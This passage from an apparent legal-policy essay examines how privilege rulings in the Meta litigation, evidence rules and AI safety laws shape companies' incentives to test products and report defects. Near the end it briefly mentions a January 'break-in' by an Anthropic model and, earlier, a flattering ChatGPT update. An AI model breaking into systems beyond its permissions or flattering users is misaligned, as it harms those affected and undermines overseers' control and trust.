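The federal court in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents. Berman (2026) quotes its reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. (Berman cites a version dated 5 June, but business groups were already quoting the same passage in January.) The court agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence could lose its protection, but found that nobody had destroyed any. In two of the documents, staff had discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST but left the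 wording alone, and in another they had discussed redesigning the study. Lawyers had also suggested edits to the slide deck, and the deck did change, but Meta still had the versions from before and after the advice, so the plaintiffs could compare them. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions and let the plaintiffs try again if those versions did not exist.

The Los Angeles ruling came from the coordinated proceeding that included *K.G.M.* The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the ruling. The court held that the privilege covers lawyers' advice about the direction of future research, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The plaintiffs could tell a jury what Meta's research had found and that Meta hadn't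 published it, but not what the lawyers had said.

The Chamber and NetChoice filed their brief on 26 January to support Meta's request that the D.C. Court of Appeals overrule Williams. They argued that companies' lawyers routinely review drafts for careless wording, and cited a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The guide includes the example of a non-lawyer employee writing "this is negligence" in a note. They warned that if advice like this might lose its protection, companies would hesitate to consult lawyers and might "self-censor internal or external communications".

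They have a point about wording. An employee who compares Instagram to a drug is expressing an opinion, and a lawyer who asks for more precise wording isn't hiding a fact. But the advice Williams described went further. That teenagers are especially vulnerable is a finding, and leaving it out makes a study less accurate.

The Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for mandamus, an exceptional order telling a lower court what to do, without holding that Williams was right. The judges would have granted the petition only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

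In California, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang upheld Meta's privilege over messages in which lawyers had urged an employee to alter a slide deck, but he ordered the company to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a narrower view of the privilege during the states' trial against Meta in Oakland. The states wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, to testify that Meta's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and not protected. She added that even if a lawyer's message is privileged, a researcher can testify about what the report contained before the lawyer saw it. But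 she doubted that Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality rather than social media.

Meta settled with the states five days later. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General announced in *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026) that the deal also resolved the District's own suit, for between $90.3 million and $129.3 million. That suit will therefore never produce a finding on whether Meta acted on its lawyers' advice.

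Arguments over Meta's use of privilege continued in the remaining cases. In September, a federal judge ordered the company to recheck its privilege claims for 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats may only have been a joke, and the order doesn't mean that Meta wrongly withheld the documents.

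### Editing research and never starting it

The four documents support part of the worry. If the researchers reported the advice accurately, Meta's lawyers tried to limit research on teenagers because they saw it as a source of liability. They gave this advice while Meta was being sued, when a damaging finding would have hurt the company most.

But the documents are better evidence of lawyers discouraging candour than of a company choosing ignorance. The lawyers could only ask for changes to research that had already been done, and Meta kept the earlier versions. Even so, editing can leave a company less informed. If a lawyer removes the worst result from a presentation, the executives who could change the product may never hear about it.

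The dispute can't show how often companies decide against doing research at all, because a study that nobody proposes has no drafts to compare. The Los Angeles ruling protects advice about the direction of future research, which makes these decisions harder to detect. A lawyer who tells researchers to delete a finding achieves little if the plaintiffs can obtain both versions, but if the lawyer tells them not to run the study, there are no findings to obtain and the jury won't hear the advice.

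Some AI companies have published damaging information despite lawsuits. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI released its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, so liability evidently didn't stop it from counting them. It left out the rate of unsatisfactory answers, perhaps because its lawyers asked it to or because it preferred to advertise the improvement.

### Making ignorance more expensive

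One remedy is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French company's deep fryer, using one bought in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court found enough evidence that the company was wilfully blind. An AI company would act similarly if it hired an auditor to test its chatbot but hid the complaints that had made it suspicious.

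In the model, when liability requires actual knowledge, the doctrine of wilful blindness raises the cost of not testing without taking anything away from victims. However, the company in the example thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance of a defect, which is too low for the doctrine to apply if it skips the test. The doctrine also adds little to an ordinary negligence claim, where constructive knowledge is enough.

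Wagner's proposal would do more because it raises q. A company that skipped a basic test would have to disprove causation, so victims would no longer lose because the company hadn't done the research. Rane's presumptions would raise q similarly. But a company that skipped a test might have to pay for some injuries its product didn't cause. Courts would also have to decide which tests count as basic, which is easier for a chemical with one main use than for a general-purpose model.

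### Making knowledge cheaper

Other remedies reduce what a company loses by finding a defect, usually by keeping some evidence from the jury.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or that its product was defective. Without this rule, a company that fixed its AI model would help its earlier victims sue. In the model, the fix still costs $12 million, but it doesn't increase what the company pays for past harm. Victims lose a simple way to show that a safer design was possible, although they can still mention the repair if the company denies that it was feasible.

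The rule offers less protection to a company that hasn't tested yet. Federal appeals courts have generally read it to cover a repair but not the investigation that led to it. If OpenAI's flattering update had injured a ChatGPT user on the Saturday before the company withdrew it, the user couldn't have used Monday's withdrawal to prove that the launch was careless. But the rule probably wouldn't have kept out the testers' notes from before the launch.

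California's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. That reasoning is less persuasive if later victims are unlikely to win.

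A privilege for self-criticism would protect a company's internal investigations from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to order the release of minutes in which a hospital's staff had reviewed patients' care, reasoning that doctors wouldn't speak frankly if their comments could be used in malpractice suits. State laws now give hospital peer review some protection, but courts have been reluctant to extend similar protection to other businesses. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews, partly because companies already have good reasons to carry them out.

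The privilege matters most for the product already on sale. If earlier victims couldn't see the test results, they could prove their claims only with probability q, whether or not the company tested. The company would then test whenever q was above 0.34, instead of above 0.53. The effect on victims depends on q.

| Chance that victims can prove their claims without the test results | What the company does without a privilege | What it does with one | Effect on victims |
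|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Doesn't test | Doesn't test | None |
| 0.4 | Doesn't test | Tests, and fixes any defect | Earlier victims recover the same, and later ones are never injured |
| 0.7 | Tests, and fixes any defect | The same | Earlier victims expect to recover $2.8 million instead of $4 million |

A privilege therefore benefits victims on balance only in the middle case, and a legislature would rarely know which case applied. It would also protect companies that found a defect and did nothing. Depending on its wording, it might have kept the warning about beauty filters from the *K.G.M.* jury. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by ending the protection for any company that didn't act on its findings within a set time.

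Aviation offers a narrower model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI companies would mainly reduce T, the cost of finding defects, because employees would report problems that the company would otherwise have to search for.

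Protected reporting does little harm to victims if it shields employees only from regulators' penalties, but it does more if it also keeps the reports out of lawsuits. Courts have disagreed about whether to keep them out. In 1997, a federal judge in Florida protected pilots' reports to their airline after an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal judge in Lexington, Kentucky, refused to protect similar reports after a crash there. Aviation also has an advantage over AI because pilots share the danger with their passengers and so have a strong personal reason to report it.

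### Legal duties to test and report

Legislators can also require companies to look for problems, so that a company that stays ignorant risks a fine even if nobody sues.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
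| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | From January 2027 |
| Colorado's revised AI law | Companies that make or use automated tools for important decisions, such as on jobs and loans | Tell people about the tool, explain adverse decisions and offer human review | From January 2027 |

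A fine raises the cost of not testing. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the company in the example were certain to pay $1 million for skipping the test, it would run the test whenever q was more than 0.24, instead of 0.34. The EU's fines can be larger, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. Even if regulators caught only one violation in 50, the expected fine at that maximum would be $6 million. That is more than the $3.4 million cost of testing, so the company would test even if no victim could prove a claim.

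These duties don't take any evidence away from victims, and may create some. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so an injured person may not learn that a report exists, but the exemption doesn't by itself stop a lawyer from requesting the report in discovery. Courts rarely treat compliance with a technical standard as conclusive proof of reasonable care. They would have good reason to be equally cautious if a company cited its compliance with SB 53, because the statute leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

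The bigger limitation is the laws' scope. SB 53 covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The pharmacy chatbot's dosing error falls far short of that. Colorado's original 2024 law would have reached more everyday harms by requiring many companies that use AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, but legislators dropped that requirement when they replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. A Colorado lender must now explain a refusal to the applicant, but explaining one refusal won't reveal that the model turns down one group too often.

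A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. The 15-day period under SB 53 begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Whether or not the January break-in by Anthropic's model would have counted under SB 53, a reporting deadline alone would have given the company no reason to search its transcripts sooner. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, which would probably cover the mole app as a medical device, address this by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life.
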